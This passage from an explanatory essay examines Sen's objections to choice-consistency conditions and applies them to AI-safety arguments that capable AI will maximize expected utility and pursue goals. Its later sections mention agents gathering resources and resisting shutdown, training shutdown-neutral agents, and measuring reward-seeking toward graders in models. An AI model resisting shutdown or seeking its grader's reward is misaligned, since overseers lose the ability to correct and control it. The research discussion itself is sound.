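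Broome objects that if people may always split outcomes in this way, transitivity rules nothing out. He suggests counting two outcomes as different only when the difference could justify a preference. If it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, Maurice has four outcomes and his preferences are transitive; otherwise, he has three and his preferences are circular. Alternatively, Broome suggests, people may draw any distinctions they like but must be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference could justify a preference. On either version, someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable before transitivity can rule anything out. Broome uses this to argue against the view, dating back to David Hume, that reason requires only that preferences be consistent with one another.

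Like Sen, Broome wants to know what the chooser cares about, but he also asks whether it is rational to care about it. Suppose a guest takes an apple only when the basket holds an even number of them, because he likes even numbers. Under Bhattacharyya and colleagues' approach, a theorist who knows this can redescribe the options and find the guest's choices consistent. Broome's rule allows this redescription only if it is rational to prefer an apple from an even-numbered basket.

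James Dreier, another philosopher, proposed a more permissive test in 1996. Maurice may count staying at home as two outcomes if he cares about what he is giving up. To find out, one asks which he would prefer, going mountaineering or staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Mamou notes that Maurice could never face this choice, because if he is choosing between home and the mountains, he gives up the mountains by staying at home, not Rome. The test therefore depends on his answer to a thought experiment and not on any choice he could make.

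Mamou also argues that the test examines the wrong option for some people. A woman might have the same circle of preferences as Maurice because visiting Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. Her trip to Rome has to be split into two options, according to whether staying at home was possible, so Dreier would have to ask about every comparison of this sort. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether a particular description is legitimate.

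### Menus as evidence

In the tea example, the menu changes what the guest knows but not what she wants, so a theorist can keep her preferences fixed and model her information. Bossert (2001) does this without probabilities in *Choices, consequences, and rationality*. Each choice may lead to any of several outcomes. The agent ranks the outcomes, and a further rule extends this ranking to sets of outcomes, so that she can compare choices whose results she does not know.

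Bossert and Suzumura apply this approach to the tea invitation. They distinguish four outcomes, which the guest ranks in this order, from best to worst:

- b: tea in a house without cocaine
- d: staying at home
- a: tea in a house where people take cocaine
- c: taking cocaine

If the host offers only tea, accepting leads to a or b, and she accepts if she ranks the uncertain prospect {a, b} above d. If he also offers cocaine, accepting tea leads to a for certain, and she stays at home because she prefers d to a. Tea on the first menu and tea on the second are different prospects, so α does not require her to treat them alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a probabilistic version of this reply for the customer who switches to steak when he hears about the snails. The news raises his probability that the steak will be good. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *Rationality, External Norms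 and the Epistemic Value of Menus*, survey possible responses to both difficulties Sen raised, external norms and the information in menus.

This repair changes the standard theory least, since decision theorists already accept that new information can change a choice. But theorists can abuse it just as they can abuse norms. If they may attribute any belief to an agent, they can explain almost any switch. For example, the diner who switches from apple pie to brownies might believe that kitchens that serve crème caramel bake bad pies. The explanation of the tea case is convincing because people know what an offer of cocaine suggests about a host. That explanation depends on the guest's beliefs as well as her aims, so it uses even more information from outside her choices than the repairs based on norms.

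### Do the examples violate α at all?

Baccelli doubts that Sen's examples are real violations. He objects that the tea example depends on which invitation comes first, but he admits that this objection assumes one real situation, with one host, about which the menus give clues. A defender of Sen could instead treat each menu as a separate hypothetical situation, in which the guest has heard only that invitation. She would then accept tea in one situation and refuse it in the other. Baccelli thinks Sen would be unwise to reply this way, because the facts about the host might then differ between the situations, and a critic could attribute the change in the guest's choice to that difference.

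Baccelli argues that a choice between menus underlies the fasting example. The man who fasts wants not eating to be his own decision. If he could choose his menu, he would prefer one with a good meal to one with only scraps, and he would still reject the scraps if a third, more lavish menu were available. These choices between menus satisfy α. However, people who fast seldom get to choose their menus, and the reader whose government bans the dissident newspaper certainly does not. Their choices from the menus they actually face still violate α in the way Sen described. Baccelli grants that this redescription limits the force of the violations without removing them altogether.

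Baccelli's treatment of the cake example is more convincing. He describes the slices by their rank on the menu instead of their physical size. The guest then always takes the same option, the second-largest slice, and so satisfies α. The condition still rules out some choices, such as taking the second-largest of three slices but the largest of two. The guest himself also thinks about the slices in terms of rank.

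Baccelli concludes that the examples weaken Sen's negative claim, that no formal condition binds every rational agent. In each example, a sensible chooser seems to satisfy α at some level of description. But the examples support a stronger version of Sen's positive claim, that a condition binds only given some assumption about preferences, because a theorist needs to know something about the agent's preferences even to say what the options are.

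The conclusion about α would be trivial if any description were allowed, since including the whole menu in the description of each option always satisfies α. It has content only if the description matches how the agent sees the options and some choices could still violate α. The conclusion also does not extend to all the classical conditions. The graduate who cannot rank the job in Oslo against the fellowship in Nairobi satisfies α but violates β and WARP, because her ranking is incomplete. Describing the two offers more fully would not necessarily enable her to rank them.

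### Peaceful coexistence or a concession to Sen

Bossert and Suzumura think their model allows the "peaceful co-existence" of Sen's criticism and the theory of rationalizable choice. They accept that nobody can judge from choices alone whether behaviour is rational, and they want to keep the traditional methods for cases where the norm is known. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose framework is more general, think such repairs support Sen, because a theorist can reformulate the apple case only if she knows that the guest cares about manners, and which manners. Otherwise she would keep the original description and call the guest inconsistent.

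The two positions are largely compatible. Bossert and Suzumura are right that the conditions become useful again once the norm is fixed. A theorist who learns how guests are supposed to behave with apples can predict what they will do with pears, and the prediction may fail. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues are right about the question Sen asked. The two-line derivation supports them by showing that the test has no force when the choices are the only evidence for the norm.

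The repairs are least useful to economists who want to study choices without referring to motives. Baccelli cites *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, as a recent, stricter version of this position, provoked by the rise of neuroeconomics. These economists need α to hold in general because the main theorems depend on it. But to defend α against Sen's examples, they have to redescribe the options according to what people care about, which means referring to motives.

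Bhattacharyya and colleagues find the same difficulty when economists use the conditions as hypotheses about behaviour rather than as standards of rationality. Suppose an experimenter observes someone violating α. Either α is false of that person or the experimenter's description of the options leaves out something that person cares about, and the observation doesn't show which. Starting from preferences instead of choices doesn't help, because a theorist must specify the options before asking whether someone's preferences are transitive.

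People's concerns can be of any kind, so an observer can never be certain that a description of the options is complete. Bhattacharyya and colleagues hold that an economist can say, at most, that a person's choices are incoherent if the description captures everything that matters to him. They do not conclude that every violation of a consistency axiom proves irrationality, or that every violation has a hidden concern behind it.

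## What the dispute means for arguments that capable AI will pursue goals

Some writers on AI safety use consistency conditions to predict how very capable machines will behave. The research group AI Impacts (2021), in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, reviews their reasoning, which usually runs as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to give up things it values for nothing.
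2. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid such losses.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as expected-utility maximizers.

An expected-utility maximizer gives each outcome a value and takes the action with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak et al., 2026) tests language models against the usual axioms: completeness, transitivity, and two conditions on gambles called independence and continuity. Independence requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the probabilities could make up for them.

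The argument needs another step to show that capable AI will pursue goals. An agent is goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Such an agent may gather resources and resist shutdown regardless of its goal, which makes it dangerous if that goal conflicts with what people want.

Sen appears in the wider literature on AI alignment; *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, lists two of his works. But Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, discuss coherence without citing him, so readers must infer how his objections bear on their arguments.

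### Trading with an incomplete ranking

The graduate prefers A+, the better-paid post in Oslo, to A, the ordinary Oslo post. She cannot rank B, the Nairobi fellowship, against either. Suppose she holds A+ and someone offers to swap it for B. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. If he then offers to swap B for A, she may accept again for the same reason. She now has A, although she could have kept A+, which she prefers. Each time, she chose a maximal option from the two available. Defenders of the coherence argument conclude that a capable agent would rank every pair.

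The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that her preferences do not force her to make both trades. She can follow a policy of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After she trades A+ for B, this policy lets her keep B but means she must refuse A. Refusing does not leave her worse off by her own preferences, because she does not prefer A to B.

Thornley also argued that this policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down x, and the policy now rules out y because y is worse than x, leaving the agent with z, which it likes less than y. By transitivity, z is also worse than x. Every option ahead was therefore worse than x, so an agent with foresight would not have turned x down.

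Thornley holds that the "coherence theorems" the first premise seems to rely on do not exist. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent who satisfies the four axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility, but the theorem is not about exploitation. Arguments about exploitation need extra assumptions, such as that the agent will not adopt Thornley's policy. Completeness also matters to the case for the other axioms, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's exploitation arguments for them assume it.

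Thornley's policy fits well with Sen's account of maximizing. The two trades can leave the graduate with A+, B or A, and of these only A+ and B are maximal. The policy stops her from ending up with A, so she gets a maximal option from the whole set. Sen's rule can leave her with A only if she applies it to one trade at a time. To follow the policy, she has to let her past choices affect later ones. She may ordinarily take A over B, but not after giving up A+, and an observer who saw only the last trade would think her inconsistent.

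A critic could fairly say that, within a single series of trades, the policy amounts to completing her ranking. Someone who swaps A+ for B and then refuses A acts as if B were her favourite. But across different series, her trades may fit no single complete ranking. She might swap B for A if she started with B, and A+ for B if she started with A+. A complete and transitive ranking that produced both trades would have to put A at least level with A+, which she denies.

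Adding chance gives the critic a better answer. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she will hold B and be offered A, or hold A+ and be offered B. If she plans to accept either offer, she has an equal chance of ending up with A or B. If she plans to refuse both, she has an equal chance of ending up with B or A+. The second plan is better by her own ranking, at least if she cares only about the possible outcomes and their probabilities, because it replaces A with A+ and changes nothing else. Yet Thornley's policy allows the first plan, since she never takes anything worse than what she gave up. To avoid it, she must compare whole plans before the toss and coordinate her answers, much as if she had decided how much salary Nairobi is worth. So an agent that plans for many possible trades has a reason to act as if its ranking were complete. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead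 it plans, and the argument doesn't determine which way it should settle the comparison.

The question has practical importance because some researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's ideas. They train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer one short run to another, but it would rank neither against a long run, just as the graduate ranks neither Oslo post against Nairobi. It would then have no reason to prevent its own shutdown in order to get a longer run. Cullen and colleagues measure this neutrality by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

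Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l).

With two lengths available, an agent that always picks the longer scores 0 for neutrality, and one that picks each half the time scores 1. In gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. This shows that training can produce such agents, but it doesn't settle whether a more capable agent, planning for many contingencies at once, would start to trade length against other things, as the coin example suggests it might. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats incomplete preferences as a requirement of safe design, not just something a designer could permit.

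### A utility function for any behaviour

An agent that maximizes expected utility may still have no goals in the worrying sense. Grace reports an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who imagines a robot that just twitches. If its utility function assigns 1 to whatever the robot in fact does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 to anything else, the robot maximizes that function perfectly. A function like this exists for any behaviour at all, so we can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

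This resembles the vacuity objection to redescribing options, except that here the theorist includes the whole history in each outcome rather than the whole menu in each option. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An airline that claimed to have exploited her would be wrong, because she wanted the trip.

Thornley holds that no utility function represents the preferences of an agent with an incomplete ranking. This is compatible with Shah's claim that some utility function fits any behaviour, because Shah is talking about what an observer sees the agent do, not what it prefers. Some function over histories fits all the graduate's trades, but that function is not her ranking of the jobs.

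Grace accepts Shah's construction but denies that it makes coherence irrelevant, because coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Coherence also depends on what goes on inside the agent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, a robot that twitches because of conflicting urges may change if it can notice the conflict and do something about it, even though some utility function already fits the twitching.

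Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball sometimes at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen wastes balls in trade. It is more likely to settle on a price of about twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades, and with a steady price it will pursue balls more effectively. According to AI Impacts, this pressure will lead an agent to change itself only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, wants to become consistent as a result, and can alter its own preferences. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans consistent.

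In the discussion afterward, Shah agreed that an agent with weak goals might develop stronger ones in this way, but still saw no proof that an intelligent system must have goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that Grace had not explained what an agent's internal preferences are, apart from its tendency to behave in certain ways. This objection is serious because Grace's reply to Shah depends on distinguishing the two. In the terms of Sen's debate, Grace appeals to an external reference but has not said how to identify it.

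### What counts as a loss

The coherence argument depends on the words "things it values" in its first premise. Ending up with A is a loss for the graduate only because she prefers A+. If she enjoyed negotiating and cared little where she worked, she might enjoy making the same two trades, and Sen would say that her ranking of comprehensive outcomes, which include how a result comes about, explains them.

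Sen's challenge is therefore a strong objection to a purely behavioural version of the argument, in which an observer sees an agent going round in circles and calls it incoherent. It is a weaker objection to a version that starts from the agent's own preferences, which already provide the external reference Sen asks for. But someone using the second version has to know roughly what a particular AI system's preferences are to predict anything about it.

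Training might supply part of the answer. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score counts money, a model that pays for a series of trades and ends up with what it started with scores badly, even if it values the trades themselves. The grader sets the standard of loss, so the argument does not need to begin with the model's preferences.

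*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this route more precise. It describes training a simple policy, a finite table of prompts and actions, with a reward that depended only on the quality of each action. Actions could also have a second trait that did not affect the reward. This trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. It could not spread if no action had it at the start. Consistency might spread in the same way if consistent answers tend to score well, even in a model that does not detect its own inconsistencies.

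Other work looks at reward-seeking, which is closer to the goal-directedness that worries Grace. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied, presumably because thinking about the reward helps in every task while a particular habit helps in only a few. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether reward-seeking grows during training, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one run without safety training. If it grows, later versions should respond more to what they believe about their grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), cited in the paper, had already found that reasoning about the grader increased over that run. Such findings are more direct evidence about whether AI systems will pursue goals than any coherence theorem, but they concern particular training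 methods, which developers could change.

### Penalties for inconsistency

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes building the axioms into a language model's training. Andrews would give the model many invented choice problems, measure how badly its answers violate an axiom, and add the result to the loss that training minimizes.

One of Andrews's penalties uses shopping decisions. Suppose that when apples cost $2 and pears $1, the model spends $10 on four apples and two pears. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8. Its first choice suggests that it prefers the first basket, and its second choice suggests the opposite. Andrews measures the conflict by how far the budgets would have to shrink for it to disappear. At $8, each budget only just covers the other basket, so the choices no longer conflict.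 The critical cost efficiency index is then 0.8 ($8 divided by $10), and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if the penalty is zero, some utility function explains all the choices.

The penalty depends only on how the model's answers compare with one another, so nobody has to label any basket as correct. This makes it easy to compute on many problems, but also means it cannot distinguish good aims from bad ones. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function, and he wants to use the penalties alongside other training signals.

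He also recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role. He doubts that answers should agree across different identities. Sen would probably approve, since the tester can infer something from the role about what the chooser is trying to do, but the role may not be enough. The model in the example buys more of whichever fruit costs more, and a shopper might sensibly do the same if she took a high price as a sign of quality. The penalty would train the model out of this behavior even if it had that reason.

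The penalties could also work against Cullen's project. An agent that picks arbitrarily between unranked options may take A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A on separate occasions. If a test treats each pick as a preference, these picks form a cycle, and training on that test would push the agent towards the complete ranking that Cullen and colleagues want to avoid.

### How consistent are language models?

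Two studies offer evidence on whether more capable AI systems are more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected models' stated preferences over many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could fit them. The fit was better for more capable models. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the four axioms, but Andrews reports that models that used more tokens for reasoning violated them much less. Both findings are what we would expect if Grace's hypothesis were true. But stated preferences about imaginary scenarios may have little influence on what a model does as an agent, and a model could become more consistent just by getting better at answering questions.

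Consistency also depends on the prompt. In an early test of GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, found average efficiency scores of 0.997 to 0.999 on budget decisions, higher than those of human subjects. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which leaves less room for violations. He also cites Wen (2025), who found that assigning a model a persona such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially lowered its score, so fixing a role does not guarantee consistent choices within it.

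*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) defends testing models for internal consistency when nobody has an answer key. An agent can be consistent even if its values differ from the tester's, and it can get a particular answer right while being inconsistent elsewhere. This is a fair reason to measure consistency separately from correctness, but it does not answer Sen's challenge, because the tester still has to decide which features of a decision the agent is allowed to respond to.

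### Adding an option

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) is the nearest thing to an experiment on Sen's own examples. The researchers tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They gave it the right answer and its strongest rival, then added a third option and checked whether the odds between the first two changed. Across 299,463 calls, every kind of added option moved the odds by more than the variation between identical runs. On banking questions, the model's top choice changed in 5 to 6% of cases with most kinds of added option, and in 15% when the added option paraphrased the wrong answer. Some of these changes may not violate property α, which allows a switch to the new option.

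Some of the shifts look like plain errors. Adding a label from an unrelated subject moved the odds even though the label received at most 0.1% of the probability, and it is hard to see what a news topic could reveal about a bank customer's question. Responding to the menu was sensible when the added option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. If a model scored each option independently, two versions of the wrong answer would take twice the share of one, and the right answer's probability would fall from 0.656 to about 0.49. With Jev, it fell only to 0.640. However, Jev gave the paraphrase only about a third of the two versions' combined share, when equivalent wording would suggest half. Part of the effect was framing, since similar options shifted the odds more when they came first in the list.

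Rajput and colleagues almost eliminated menu dependence by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. The two formats may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that not all menu dependence is a defect. A list of possible answers can help clarify what a question means, much as Sen's guest learns something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

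Survey questions raise the same problem. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates family "very important" with probability 84% and "not very important" with probability 7%. When "not at all important" is removed from the list, the figures become 75% and 15%. A person might reasonably read "not very important" differently once it is the lowest answer available. That could explain why someone who would have chosen the missing answer picks "not very important" instead, but it hardly explains why "very important" becomes so much less likely, so this too looks like an error.

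In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), adding a road that was clearly worse than an existing one made a language model more likely to take the existing road, though it rarely took the new one. People show this decoy effect too. It would be a mistake in a navigation system, but the model was used to represent human travellers, so here it might be accurate. Sen's argument implies that whether the same choices count as a failure or a success depends on what they are for.

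Many other tests concern only framing. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between pairs of gambles shown in both orders. Position never decided the choice when one gamble was better in every respect. It decided 14% of choices when higher returns came with higher risk, and 42% when the gambles had equal estimated utility. Letting position break a tie is harmless. The 14% is more interesting because the models might have been indifferent or might have had no ranking. An experimenter could test this by improving one gamble slightly. If position still decided the choice, indifference would be a less likely explanation.

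### An AI that misreads the menu

An AI system may also choose oddly because it has misunderstood what is on offer. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) give the example of a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from a political science journal. They cite Baigent and Gaertner's model of the polite guest. In their own model, the AI replaces each menu S with its interpretation I(S), which may leave out options or add new ones, and picks the best option in I(S) according to a fixed strict ranking. The only restriction is that if S is part of T, then I(S) is part of I(T).

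They prove that a set of choices fits this model exactly when it satisfies a condition they call No Shifted Cycles. If the AI picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that includes everything on the small one, then it had y in view both times and must rank x above y. The condition requires that rankings inferred this way never form a cycle.

The condition can also be applied to Sen's polite guest, though Kops and Tsakas do not attempt this. The guest takes nothing (x) when there is one apple (y), but takes y when there is a second apple. The second choice implies that y ranks above x. Suppose she also takes y when it is the only option. Then y was in view when she chose x from {x, y}, so x must rank above y, and the rankings form a cycle. Misreading of this kind therefore cannot explain her behaviour. An engineer who saw an AI system choose as she does would have to look for another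 explanation, such as a norm.

Even when choices fit the model, they often reveal only part of the AI's ranking. Kops and Tsakas describe a case with three options in which the AI's recommendations reveal that it ranks x above y, but not where it ranks z. The weak axiom holds exactly when the choices fit a version of the model in which the AI reads every menu correctly, and only then do the choices reveal the whole ranking in the usual way. Otherwise, an AI could make every recommendation its user would want and still rank the options differently from the user.
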